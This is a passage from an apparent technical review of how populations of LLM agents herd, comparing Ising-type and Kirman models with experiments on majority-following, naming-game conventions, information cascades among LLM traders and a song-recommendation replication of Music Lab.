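Ballesteros and colleagues instead estimate β from repeated votes, by finding the value at which the model gives the observed average squared margin. This would be risky with LLM agents, because a prompt that made all agents lean the same way, in a direction that varied from vote to vote, would widen the margins and raise the estimate even if the agents didn't imitate each other.

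The predictions for large N also assume that β stays fixed as the population grows. De Marzo and colleagues found that β eventually fell in larger groups for most models, so an LLM population could stop herding at some size for a reason neither theory includes.

### Economic versions and who sees whom

Economists and physicists have adapted these models in several ways, and the versions differ most in what an agent knows about the others.

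In Brock and Durlauf's *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I* (2001), each person's payoff has a private part, a random part and a part that rises with the share of others she expects to choose the same option. Because she acts on expectations, she doesn't have to observe anyone else's choice. *Collective behaviours in the stock market* (2014) restates the model with buying and selling among the possible choices, and describes the agents as acting on their beliefs about the average choice without communicating. At equilibrium those beliefs are correct, which leads back to m = tanh(βm), where β is now the strength of the social payoff relative to the random part. When β is above the threshold, there are several equilibria. Brock and Durlauf used the model to explain sharp differences in behaviour between otherwise similar groups.

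In Brock and Durlauf's model, agents benefit from conforming, unlike in the strict test with two equal assets. Brock and Durlauf solved only for the equilibrium. Bouchaud objects that a real population may take far too long to reach it, as do Holehouse and Pollitt.

Bouchaud's review centres on the random-field Ising model, in which each agent has a fixed lean f towards one of two options, and the leans vary across the population. Agents also respond to public information F and to the average opinion m, which is weighted by an imitation strength J. An agent picks option A when f + F + Jm is positive. Agents can learn the average opinion without consulting one another. Bouchaud notes that book sales and opinion polls make it public, and suggests that the price change can do the same in a market.

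Suppose F is zero and the leans follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. When m rises slightly from zero, the agents who change sides are those whose leans were close to zero. Their number depends on the height of the bell curve there, ρ(0), and the population tips when 2Jρ(0) exceeds 1, which means J above about 1.25σ. (Bouchaud prints 2.5σ, but his own condition gives half that.) Imitation therefore has to be stronger to tip a more varied population. Copies of one model with one prompt have little lasting variety, so on this theory they should tip more easily than a mixture of models and personas.

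The quantity 2Jρ is also the average number of agents that switch as a direct result of one agent switching. Below 1, these chains of switching die out. Near 1, their sizes vary enormously, and a small change in F can occasionally move a large part of the population. Above 1, F may fall for a long time without visible effect, because each agent still sees confident peers, until a slight further fall sets off a collapse. To restore confidence, F must then rise well above the level at which the collapse happened.

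Without noise, a random-field agent gives the same answer every time it is asked alone. Bouchaud notes that a population of such agents can look identical to one whose members change their minds at random, as long as the agents don't interact, but that the two populations behave differently once they do. A 50–50 split among LLM agents could come from random sampling in each agent or from fixed differences between them, and asking each agent the same question repeatedly would show which.

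Bouchaud and a colleague tested the random-field model on events outside finance. Near the threshold, the peak speed of a social change should scale as its duration to the power −2/3, compared with −1 without imitation. The estimated exponents were −0.71 for the fall in European birth rates, −0.62 for the spread of mobile phones and −0.64 for the way applause dies out after concerts. These results favour imitation, but Bouchaud concedes that there is still no convincing argument linking the model's avalanches to price moves in financial markets.

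In *Herd behavior and aggregate fluctuations in financial markets*, Cont and Bouchaud link any two of N traders with probability c/N, so that each has c links on average. All traders who are connected, directly or through others, form a cluster and act as one. In each period a cluster buys, sells or stays out at random, independently of the other clusters, and the price moves in proportion to total demand. Cont and Bouchaud rejected the assumption that everyone imitates everyone because it leads to a distribution of returns with either a bell curve or two separate peaks, while actual stock returns have a single peak at zero and fat tails.

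When c is close to 1, most clusters are small but a few are huge, and the price jumps whenever a huge one trades. Cont and Bouchaud measure how fat the tails are by excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve and between 2 and 50 for daily returns. With c = 0.9 and 1,000 orders per period, their formula gives about 10. Once c reaches 1, a single cluster contains a large fraction of the market, and the market crashes if that cluster sells.

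Members of a cluster agree completely from the outset, and the model does not explain why. Cont and Bouchaud suggest that a cluster may be a mutual fund, whose investors share one manager. It could equally be a set of accounts run by one LLM, which would agree because of a shared cause rather than imitation. *Econophysics of Stock and Foreign Currency Exchange Markets* points out that the model also contains no correlations over time, so it cannot explain why turbulent periods last.

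*Expectation bubbles in a spin model of markets* (Bornholdt, 2001) gives each trader two conflicting motives. Traders sit on a grid and tend to do what their nearest neighbours do, as in the original Ising model. They also see the market's average position, and the more lopsided it is, the more they tend to change sides. A trader in the majority may want to get out before a crash, and one in the minority may grow impatient with poor returns.

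Bornholdt simulated 1,024 such traders at a temperature where neighbour-following alone would have made the market one-sided. The market stayed at a lopsided value for a while, then entered a turbulent phase and settled at a different value. He compares the lopsided periods to bubbles without any fundamental cause. The simulated returns had fat tails and clustered volatility. When he made every trader always favour the global minority, the average position quickly fell to near zero and large swings disappeared. In *Bornholdt's spin model of a market dynamics in high dimensions*, Yamano extended the model to grids with more dimensions, where each trader has more neighbours.

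### Objections

Critics say these models resemble real markets only when tuned. Bornholdt noted that large fluctuations usually appear in spin models only near the threshold, but answered that his market becomes turbulent over a wide range of temperatures below the threshold temperature. Cont and Bouchaud raised a similar concern about setting c just below 1. They replied that a range of values is enough, and that price moves might push c back down whenever it reached 1, though they did not model this. Later users have still had to choose their settings carefully. For example, *Phase Transitions in Financial Markets Using the Ising Model* (2025) applied Bornholdt's model and adjusted its parameters empirically to get a good simulation.

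The objection matters less for whether LLM agents can herd. Fat-tailed returns may require β to be close to the threshold, but a lasting majority on one side only requires β to be above it, by any amount.

The lack of prices and budgets is a more serious limitation. In the Curie-Weiss model, traders never run out of cash, and buying never makes the asset more expensive. Yamano observes that an earlier spin model of a market also left out the influence of prices on traders' decisions. Bornholdt's minority motive roughly substitutes for the tendency of rising prices to deter buyers. Whether the price strengthens or weakens a herd depends on how agents interpret it, which cannot be determined from the theory.

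Whether budgets limit a herd depends on what +1 means. If it means placing a buy order, a population at m = 0.86 would have to keep buying indefinitely, and its cash would run out long before any reversal. If it means holding the asset rather than cash, the population can stay at that level without spending more, so the long-lived herds of the Curie-Weiss model make more sense under this reading. Cont and Bouchaud treat total demand as a change in price, which fits orders, while Bornholdt treats the average position as the price itself, which fits holdings.

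There is no strong reason to believe that people follow the tanh curve. Bouchaud reviews the arguments for it and concludes that its main attraction is mathematical convenience. He also shows that other S-shaped curves that are steepest at the centre have a threshold too. Agents need not have equal majority forces either; in a mixed population, the average β has to exceed 1.

If agents ignore small majorities but follow large ones, the response curve is shallow at the centre (m = 0) and steep further out. An even split and a herd can then both be stable, in which case a population that starts evenly split stays that way until something pushes it far enough. An experimenter who measured only the slope at m = 0 would wrongly conclude that such agents cannot sustain a herd, so experimenters need to measure the whole curve.

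## Experiments that measure how strongly LLM agents follow a majority

De Marzo and colleagues ran groups of agents on ten models from 2023 and 2024 and measured each model's response curve. Newer models have since surpassed all ten, so the results are out of date, but later studies have applied the same method to models from 2025 and 2026.

### Two letters with no meaning

The experiment comes close to the strict test of herding without news. Agents choose between two options called k and z, and earn nothing from either choice. At each update the program picks one agent at random and sends its model a list of all the other agents, under random names, with the letter each one currently supports. The prompt includes a question about which opinion the agent wants to support, but leaves out the agent's own current letter and anything from earlier turns. Half the agents start on each letter,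 and a run lasts ten sweeps.

Interaction alone took every group of 50 agents running on the stronger models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, from an even split to complete agreement (20 groups per model). No group of that size running on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku became unanimous. Groups running on Llama 3 70B moved clearly towards agreement but did not reach it within ten sweeps.

The response curves explain these differences. The Ising-type curve fitted every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which went somewhat against small majorities. The majority force β differed from model to model. Groups of N agents stay near balance when β is below 1, become lopsided when it is above 1, and agree quickly only when it is above about ½ ln N.

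For most models β fell as the group grew, so each model had a critical group size at which β dropped below ½ ln N. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above this threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. The critical size rose roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

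These critical sizes are for unanimity, but a market can be badly one-sided without being unanimous. For N = 30 agents, ½ ln N is 1.7, and a population with a majority force of β = 1.7 settles with about 96% of its members on one side. The imbalance disappears only when the group is large enough for β to fall to 1.

### Reading a list and reading a count

β may have fallen because the models lost count or because of the social nature of the prompt. De Marzo and colleagues tested the first explanation by asking models for the more frequent letter in a sequence. On sequences of 501 letters in which each letter's share was between 40% and 60%, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4o 76%. Accuracy fell little, if at all, as the sequences got longer. GPT-3.5 Turbo counted as well as models that followed majorities far more closely, so the researchers concluded that the effect came from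 the social nature of the prompt.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) repeated the measurement on six models with the original prompt and came to a different conclusion. When 75% of the other agents supported a letter, the models adopted it every time, at every group size. Only the response to slight majorities weakened as the list grew. Itkin describes the critical size as a limit of perception, because the models fail to notice a slight majority in a list of several hundred names. When Itkin added the number of agents supporting each letter to the prompt, GPT-4o's β stopped falling with group size. DeepSeek's β stayed at about 1.9 across group sizes with or without these totals.

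| Model | Critical size, De Marzo and colleagues (β = ½ ln N) | Critical size, Itkin (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (Itkin: Llama 3.3 70B) | about 30 | about 1,600 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | about 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | about 1,600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-chat | not tested | none |
| GLM-5.2 | not tested | none |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | not tested | none |

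The critical sizes in the two columns are hard to compare. Itkin used a lower threshold, which by itself makes the sizes larger, and acknowledges that the method overestimates β in small groups. The estimated β did not decline in the three models released after the original study, which is a more useful result than the sizes.

The two explanations may be compatible. When Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, its β did not fall with group size. The model can apparently find the majority in a long list when that is its task, but does so less reliably when it is asked which opinion it wants to support. Printing the totals seems to remove this difference.

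An LLM trader is more likely to see a summary, such as the share of accounts that hold an asset, or the price, than a list of 500 names. If Itkin's result with totals carries over to such summaries, β does not fall as the population grows, so herding does not die out at any size. A model that reads totals perfectly and always follows the majority would join even a majority of 5,050 against 4,950, an imbalance that 10,000 independent agents often produce by chance. The evidence is thin, however, because Itkin tried totals on two models and did not separately control for the extra sentence that the totals added to the prompt.

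*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) also uses counts. It tells an agent how many of its ten peers have accepted a claim and computes the probability of adoption from the model's token probabilities, which avoids sampling error. The prompt describes the remaining peers as not having weighed in, so the result shows how the agent responds to support when nobody is opposed, whereas a trader usually faces buyers and sellers at once.

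Itkin's measurements also imply that the critical size limits how herds start but is little help in predicting whether they last. Agents that overlook a 52% majority but always join a 75% majority have the kind of response curve that makes both an even split and a herd stable. In a group above the critical size, a shock that pushed the split to 75–25 could therefore leave the group one-sided long after the shock had passed.

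### Preferences for a name

Most LLMs prefer some option names to others, even when the names mean nothing. De Marzo and colleagues found a strong preference for "yes" over "no" and much weaker preferences between letters. To cancel the weaker preferences, they swapped the two names with probability ½ at each update, so that a preference for either letter favored neither side. This failed for "yes" and "no" because the preference was so strong that the averaged curve no longer rose steadily with the majority.

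Swapping can also hide a tendency to herd. With a shared bias h, the response curve becomes

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

Averaging this over both assignments of the names reduces the slope at an even split from β to β[1 − tanh²(βh)]. If an agent with β = 3 picks its favourite name 93% of the time when the others are evenly split, its measured slope after swapping would be about 0.77, which would appear too low for a herd. Swapping also adds randomness, since a model that always answered k at an even split would seem to pick each name half the time. In a market, company names stay fixed between decisions, so the curve without swapping is more relevant.

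In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) measured that curve for nine models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 3 27B. They used 100 pairs of opinions, mostly political, with a few harmless ones such as coffee and tea. They kept the options' names but shuffled the list of agents at every update, so that neither option gained from its position. The curve with β and h fitted almost all combinations of model and opinion pair.

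When β is above 1, a herd can persist even against the models' shared bias, as long as the size of h stays below

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β)·artanh √(1 − 1/β).

At β = 1.5, a herd on the side agents disfavour can last if agents shown an even split choose their preferred option less than about 60% of the time. The limit rises to 74% at β = 2 and 93% at β = 3. About 60% of the opinion pairs met this condition for Gemma 3 27B and for Gemini, and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. The researchers then started groups with 95% of agents on the side the model disfavoured, using 20 pairs per model and ten runs per pair. The formula correctly identified which pairs had groups that stayed on that side and which had groups that returned to the preferred side.

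The 2026 study also contradicts the earlier finding that β declines with group size. In tests of three models on three opinion pairs, β stayed the same or rose slightly as the group grew from 20 to 500 agents, while the bias tended to shrink. Together with Itkin's results, this suggests that the decline was specific to particular older models.

These figures might differ with more reasoning, which the 2026 study switched off or minimized in models that offered it. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that reasoning models generally herded less than others when recommending songs. Yet two reasoning models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, followed majorities most closely in Itkin's test. One explanation is that a model choosing between meaningless letters can reason only about how many others chose each one, whereas it can judge a song on its merits.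 A stock is more like a song, because a model can judge it on its merits too.

Finally, De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, to groups of 50 and later removed them. On one political question, 35 stubborn agents moved a Gemma group to the side it disfavoured, and the group stayed there after they were removed. On another, the model's bias was too strong for a herd against it to last, and the group returned to its original side even after 225 stubborn agents had been added. The researchers report that for some pairs, a stubborn group of less than 10% is enough to tip the population.

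### Conventions formed in pairs

Agents can also reach agreement without seeing the whole group. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had agents play a naming game. Two randomly picked agents each choose a name from a list. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they do not. Each agent sees its last five encounters in its prompt but is not told that it belongs to a population.

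Groups of 24 agents choosing among ten letters always settled on a single letter. Groups using Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about 15 rounds, and those using Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents needed a similar number of rounds. This is a weaker test of herding than the experiment with k and z, because agents earn points for matching and so have a reason to follow one another.

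The populations also favoured particular letters, although the researchers randomized the order of the list for every player at every encounter. Some of this came from individual preferences. Agents offered the whole alphabet overwhelmingly chose A. But a collective bias also appeared when individual agents had none. With only Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 agents picked M 50.8% of the time on their first move, which is indistinguishable from chance, and 56.3% of the time by the third encounter.

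The bias arose because the agents responded differently to mirror-image histories. After playing Q and then M without a match either time, an agent repeated M 55% of the time, but after playing M and then Q without a match, it repeated Q only 15% of the time. Asking an agent for its choice in isolation would not reveal this. To rule out a built-in bias, an experimenter therefore has to check that the agent treats the two options alike in every situation it may meet, as well as at the start.

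Once a group had settled on a letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues added committed agents that always used the other one. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2, and was higher when the group had settled on the letter it favoured. Some Llama 3.1 groups that started on the less favoured letter switched to the other without any committed agents.

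The word a group agrees on is more predictable in larger groups. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded the probability of each choice for every possible memory and used these tables to simulate populations too large to run on the models. In small groups, early chance could decide the winning word, but above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words. Agents' individual preferences did not reliably predict the winner. When the choice was between "her" and "his", two models' populations converged on "her" and two others' on "his", although agents of all four models had nearly identical preferences on their own.

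A large population of LLM traders might therefore herd in the same direction every time, because their interaction has amplified or created a shared bias.

### Which theory the data fit

The experiment with k and z can directly test Kirman's model. Because agents do not know which side they are on, they choose afresh at every turn. In Kirman's terms, this means 2ε + r = 1, so the response curve must be the straight line ½[1 + (1 − 2ε)m]. An agent shown a 60–40 split would then pick the majority option at most 60% of the time. An agent with β = 3.75, the value at which theory matched GPT-4 Turbo's speed of agreement, would pick it 82% of the time, which no choice of ε and r can reproduce.

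The speed of agreement is also evidence against Kirman's model. If agents copied one random other agent at every turn, a group would need about 0.69N sweeps to become unanimous from an even split, or 35 sweeps for 50 agents. GPT-4 Turbo groups of that size became unanimous within ten sweeps. The time to agreement grew only slowly as group size increased to 1,000 agents, as the Ising-type model predicts, although De Marzo and colleagues ran the largest size only once. For models with β below 1, the measured curves are closer to a straight line, so Kirman's model is harder to rule out.

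A ten-sweep run with 50 agents cannot show both the herds and the reversals typical of Kirman's model. A herd in that model lasts about 1/(2ε) sweeps, so reversals would be visible within ten sweeps only if ε were about 0.05 or more. At ε = 0.05, 50 agents would have a Kirman ratio of about 2.7 and would usually be balanced. They would usually be one-sided only if ε were below 0.02, and their herds would then last more than 25 sweeps.

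The experiment with stubborn agents also helps test the two models. A Kirman population would drift back towards an even split after the stubborn agents had gone. The Gemma group that stayed on its new side fits the Ising-type model better, provided the researchers watched it for longer than 1/(2ε) sweeps.

No published study appears to have fitted Kirman's ε and r to LLM agents. The closest work, Tanaka's *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026), models agents that each hold a probability for every label. A speaker draws one label from its probabilities, and the listener shifts its own probabilities towards that label. When no label has an advantage, communication favours none of them on average, as in Kirman's model, and chance alone drives the group to agreement. Unlike Kirman's ants, Tanaka's agents never switch spontaneously, so once they all agree, they stay in agreement.

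In naming games with GPT-4o, groups of 8 sometimes agreed on "Dog" and sometimes on "Cat", while groups of 800 consistently agreed on "Cat" because a slight bias outweighed chance. Tanaka's model also predicts that, without bias, the number of rounds to consensus grows in proportion to the population, but Flint Ashery and colleagues found no such growth up to 200 agents. Memory may explain the difference. An agent that sides with the majority of its last five partners has a response slope of 1.875 at an even split, well above the Ising threshold, even though it never sees the whole population. LLM agents that meet one at a time therefore don't necessarily behave like Kirman's ants.

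The largest test of an Ising-type rule is *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026), which studied conversations in more than 10,000 groups, most of them with 32 agents. Each agent had its own persona or expertise and exchanged short messages with friendly and unfriendly neighbours over eight rounds. The questions were mathematical problems with two possible answers, or political statements. The researchers fitted a rule with separate weights for friendly and unfriendly neighbours. On a scale where predicting that no agent changes its mind scores 50%, the rule scored 75–86% for the next round on held-out questions. It scored about 80% for a group of 64 in which half the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

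For every model and type of question, the fitted groups were on average on the ordered side of the threshold, where agents move towards firm opinions. El and colleagues compared their rule with simpler ones, such as following the global average, but not with a recruitment model like Kirman's, so the good fit does not rule out his model. Their rule also ignores the reasons given in the messages. On mathematical problems, agents with the correct answer had more influence than agents with the wrong one, which a pure majority rule would not predict.

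*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) models debates with an Ising-type equation that includes a shared bias. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) fits models in which each agent moves towards a weighted average of the others' views. These models fit most of the tested LLMs fairly well in groups of five, and fit Mistral Large worst. Averaging can bring agents' views together but cannot move them outside their initial range, so it would not turn a balanced group with moderate opinions into an extreme one.

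A decisive comparison would use a model that contains both theories' mechanisms, such as the noisy nonlinear voter model analysed in *Universality of noise-induced transitions in nonlinear voter models* (2025). In this model, an agent chooses at random with probability a. Otherwise it switches with a probability equal to the share of agents on the other side, raised to some power. A power of 1 gives Kirman's model. With a power above 1, agents respond disproportionately to majorities, and recruitment can pull the group away from an even split. At a power of 2, for example, an even split is unstable when a is below one third. An experimenter could estimate the power by measuring how often LLM agents that know which side they are on switch at different splits.

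### Trading prompts

Few experiments have measured majority-following in a trading task. Itkin gave DeepSeek and GPT-4o the recent price trend, a signal of what their peers were doing, and their own profit or loss, then asked them for trades. Both models tended to follow the trend and their peers. Itkin then simulated a simple market of traders whose behaviour was fitted to these responses. When trades moved the price moderately, herding was too weak to produce fat tails, and returns stayed close to a bell curve. When trades moved the price more, excess kurtosis rose above 7. The agents' measured response was therefore not enough to predict whether the market would herd.

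*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) showed agents in a simulated stock market how many others were using each trading style. It compared 16 agents prompted to have a tendency to herd with 16 that were not. Across four models, the agents prompted to herd were not consistently more likely to switch to the majority's style, and the differences between the groups were small. Telling an agent to herd may therefore have little effect on how strongly it follows the majority. The majority force measured with meaningless letters may also overstate how closely LLM traders follow one another, since a trading prompt includes prices and past performance that the model can weigh against the majority's choice.

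## Experiments in which LLM agents choose one after another

The agents in the previous experiments could change their minds repeatedly, and few had private information. Traders often do have private information, and each order stays on record for later traders to see. Economists study this situation with models in which agents act one after another, once each. Two experiments have tested LLMs in this setting. LLMs that recommended songs followed one another far more than people did, but LLMs that traded an asset followed one another less than finance professionals did.

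### When following others is rational

Banerjee, and separately Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, published the basic theory in 1992. Suppose analysts decide in turn whether to buy a stock that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time and sees earlier analysts' decisions but not their signals.

Wang (2026), in *AI in Information Cascades*, gives an example. The first analyst has a good signal and buys. Everyone can infer her signal from the purchase, so the public probability that the stock is good rises from 50% to 70%. The second analyst also has a good signal and buys, which raises it to 84.5%. The third has a bad signal, but it lowers her estimate only to 70% because she has inferred the two earlier good signals, so she buys anyway. She would have bought with either signal, so the fourth analyst learns nothing from her purchase. He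 is in the same position she was in, so he buys too, as does everyone after him.

In an information cascade, agents copy earlier choices instead of following their own signals. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) shows that agents follow their own signals until one option leads by two, which starts a cascade. With signals that are 70% accurate, this takes three or four decisions on average, and the cascade favours the wrong option 15.5% of the time. If 100 analysts pooled their signals instead, the majority of signals would be wrong less than once in 10,000 cases.

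The result depends on how an analyst breaks the tie when her signal contradicts the choice of her only predecessor. The rule above assumes that she follows her own signal. In *Learning to Unlearn* (2025), she follows her predecessor instead, so a cascade starts with the second analyst and is wrong 30% of the time.

Cascades are fragile because the public probability stops rising once they begin. *A Bayesian model of information cascades* (2021) explains that a wrong cascade would last forever if nothing intervened, but new public information can break it. In Wang's example, one published signal as accurate as each analyst's own would be enough to break a cascade even after a thousand purchases, because those purchases reveal only two signals.

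In this theory, agents imitate others because others' choices carry information. Choices between meaningless letters carry none, so when LLMs followed the majority in choosing letters, it cannot have been this kind of cascade.

People form cascades in the laboratory, but less readily than the theory predicts. *Information Cascades on Arbitrary Topologies* (2016) describes the classic experiment by Anderson and Holt, in which an urn holds either two red marbles and one blue or two blue and one red. Players take turns to draw a marble privately, put it back and announce whether they think the urn is mostly red or mostly blue. If the first two say red, the third should say red whichever marble she drew. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) cites a 2010 review of such experiments by Weizsäcker, which found that people followed their own private signals more often than was best for them. An LLM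 that herds less than people do may therefore be further from the best strategy.

### What an adjusting price changes

In Wang's example, the stock costs the same however many people have bought it. Avery and Zemsky (1998) added a market maker that resets the price after every trade to the asset's expected value, given all the trades so far.

Suppose an asset will turn out to be worth either 100 or 0, with equal probability. Its price starts at 50, rises to 70 after one purchase and reaches 84.5 after two. A third trader with a bad signal still values the asset at 70, as before, but it now costs 84.5, so she should sell. The price already reflects everything she could learn from earlier trades, so only her own signal can move her valuation above or below it. Every trade therefore reveals the trader's signal, and no cascade can start.

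Herding can return if traders know something the market maker does not. In one version of the model that Hansen and Lee describe, the market maker assigns only a 15% chance that something has changed the asset's value. It therefore treats most trades as noise, and two purchases raise the price only from 50 to about 58. Traders who receive a signal know that something has happened and that 95% of the others are also informed. After those purchases, a trader with a bad signal values the asset at about 69, so she should ignore the signal and buy.

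### LLM traders with a private signal

Cipriani and Guarino tested this model in 2009 on 32 finance professionals in London, in groups of eight. Hansen and Lee repeated the experiment with four LLMs from 2024 and early 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. In each period, every agent states what it would do after a white signal (good news) and after a blue one (bad news). The program then picks one agent to trade, and the others see the trade and the new price.

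Asking an agent what it would do under each signal shows directly whether the signal affects its choice. If it would buy either way, it is ignoring the signal. Hansen and Lee call this herding if most earlier trades were purchases, and contrarian behavior if most were sales.

They ran the experiment with a price that adjusted fully, with one that adjusted slowly because the market maker had doubts, and with one fixed at 50. The figures for LLMs are averages over the four models. The breakdown of the professionals' choices comes from Hansen and Lee's 2026 slides.

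| | Full adjustment: professionals | Full adjustment: LLMs | Slow adjustment: professionals | Slow adjustment: LLMs | Fixed price: LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trades on its signal, whichever it is | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% | 99.7% |
| Trades on one signal, stays out on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Makes the same trade on either signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of all decisions that were herding | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
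| Decisions in which herding would pay | 0% | 0% | 40% | 37% | 38% |

The LLMs never herded, and the professionals herded in only 5–6% of decisions. This gap is smaller than the one in Hansen and Lee's summary, where professionals ignored their signals in around 20% of decisions, against 0–9% for the LLMs. The summary is right for full adjustment, but the figure under slow adjustment was 12%. When traders ignored their signals, they often traded against the majority or when earlier purchases and sales were equal.

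The models behind these averages differed widely. With full adjustment, Llama 3 traded on its signal 98% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Nova Pro did so less than 40% of the time, mostly because they didn't trade when they received one of the two signals. Each model's figures come from about 250 answers in only four sessions. Runs with slow adjustment that lasted 20 periods instead of eight also produced no herding.

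The LLMs' explanations suggest that they did not learn from earlier trades. In one session with slow adjustment, the other agents had bought four times and sold once, and the price stood at 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, using only the signal's accuracy. With the earlier trades included, the correct values were 96 and 83, so buying was right in both cases.

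The same mistake accounts for the contrarian trades. In another session the price had fallen to about 15 after four sales, and two agents were willing to buy even after a bad signal because they still valued the asset at 30. In about 63% of all explanations, the agents calculated the value from the signal alone. When the price was fixed, Llama 3 instead mentioned earlier trades or the market trend in two thirds of its explanations, yet it followed its signal every time.

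Hansen and Lee call trading on one's own signal "rational", but it earns less than herding when herding is profitable. With slow adjustment, the LLMs earned an expected 3.8 units per decision, compared with 15 for agents that Hansen and Lee had told when to herd. Most of these LLMs did not use the information that the crowd provided, so the absence of herding is poor evidence that LLMs resist a crowd.

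The agents that received advice did herd, in about 47% of decisions with slow adjustment and 48% at a fixed price. Hansen and Lee describe this advice as guiding the models to maximize profit, but the prompt stated in each period whether it was best to follow the herd and buy, or sell, regardless of the signal. Even so, Nova Pro never herded under slow adjustment. Telling agents that they were professional traders or profit-maximizing robo-advisers, without saying when to herd, gave results close to the original ones. An LLM can evidently follow an instruction to herd, but these models did not work out on their own when herding was best.

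Changing the signals' colours had a larger effect. With green for good news and red for bad, the results were much the same as with white and blue. With red for good news and green for bad, the share of decisions that followed the signal fell to 20% under full adjustment, 51% under slow adjustment and 23% at a fixed price. Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded against its signal every time. Llama 3 often bought after a green signal although the instructions said it was bad news. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. Some of Llama 3's purchases counted as herding because earlier agents had also bought, but if the agents all associated green with rising prices, they would all buy without imitating each other.

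The economist Haoyang Liu, discussing Hansen and Lee's paper at a conference, asked what would count as private information for an LLM, since almost everything it can read is public. He also noted that the human data predate 2009, and suggested that the models might have learned to avoid herding from finance professionals who helped train them.

Liu's question about private information also matters for the theory, because the theory assumes that each agent's signal is independent of the others'. Wang argues that runs of identical actions become more likely when people rely on the same AI signal. If the first two analysts in his example had both bought because of the same AI report, their purchases would count as only one signal. A third analyst whose own signal is bad should then be indifferent, but she will buy if she thinks the two purchases were independent.

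### Songs with a running count

The song experiment has no correct answer and no price. It is modelled on Music Lab, in which Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. They divided participants among nine separate "worlds", and in all but one, people could see how often others in their world had downloaded each song. The counts made success more unequal and harder to predict, because each world produced its own hits.

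In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues repeated the design with 168,480 agents running on 13 models. They used 48 newly generated songs, so none could have been in the models' training data. Each agent had a persona with an age, a country and favourite genres. The agent picked four songs from the 48 titles, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Each recommendation added one to the song's count before the next agent's turn.

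All agents in a world ran on the same model. Each model had one independent world of 1,440 agents, who saw no counts. It also had eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents, who saw the counts beside titles listed in random order, and eight strong-influence worlds of the same size, where agents saw the counts with the most recommended songs listed first.

The researchers measured how far the counts moved a population from its independent judgment by comparing each song's share of recommendations with its share in the independent world. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p·log(p/q), where p is a song's share with counts visible and q its share without. It is zero when the shares are identical. The average divergence for LLMs was about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5 was close to the human level, while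 Gemma 3 4B, a small model, was at more than eight times that level.

Outcomes also varied between worlds that started out the same. The researchers measured this unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share between pairs of worlds. Models without reasoning were more than twice as unpredictable as people, and reasoning models were slightly more unpredictable than people on average. Under strong influence, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people.

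Later agents' choices depended heavily on those of the first 30. The table shows how songs' shares among the first 30 agents correlate with their shares among all later agents, and how their overall shares correlate with their shares in the independent world. The capability scores come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks.

| | Capability score | Match with independent world, weak / strong influence | Match with first 30 agents, weak / strong influence |
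|---|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | – | 0.74 / 0.56 | 0.32 / 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48 | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.95 / 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.89 / 0.82 | 0.82 / 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.77 / 0.79 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7 | 0.35 / 0.15 | 0.93 / 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1 | 0.31 / 0.12 | 0.79 / 1.00 |

Copies of one model have similar preferences and would agree to some extent even without seeing any counts, so a close match between later agents and the first 30 does not by itself prove imitation. Similar preferences may explain much of the match for GPT-5, whose choices stayed close to those in its independent world. They cannot explain the results for Gemma 3 4B, whose later agents almost perfectly reproduced an early ranking that had little to do with the songs' independent appeal.

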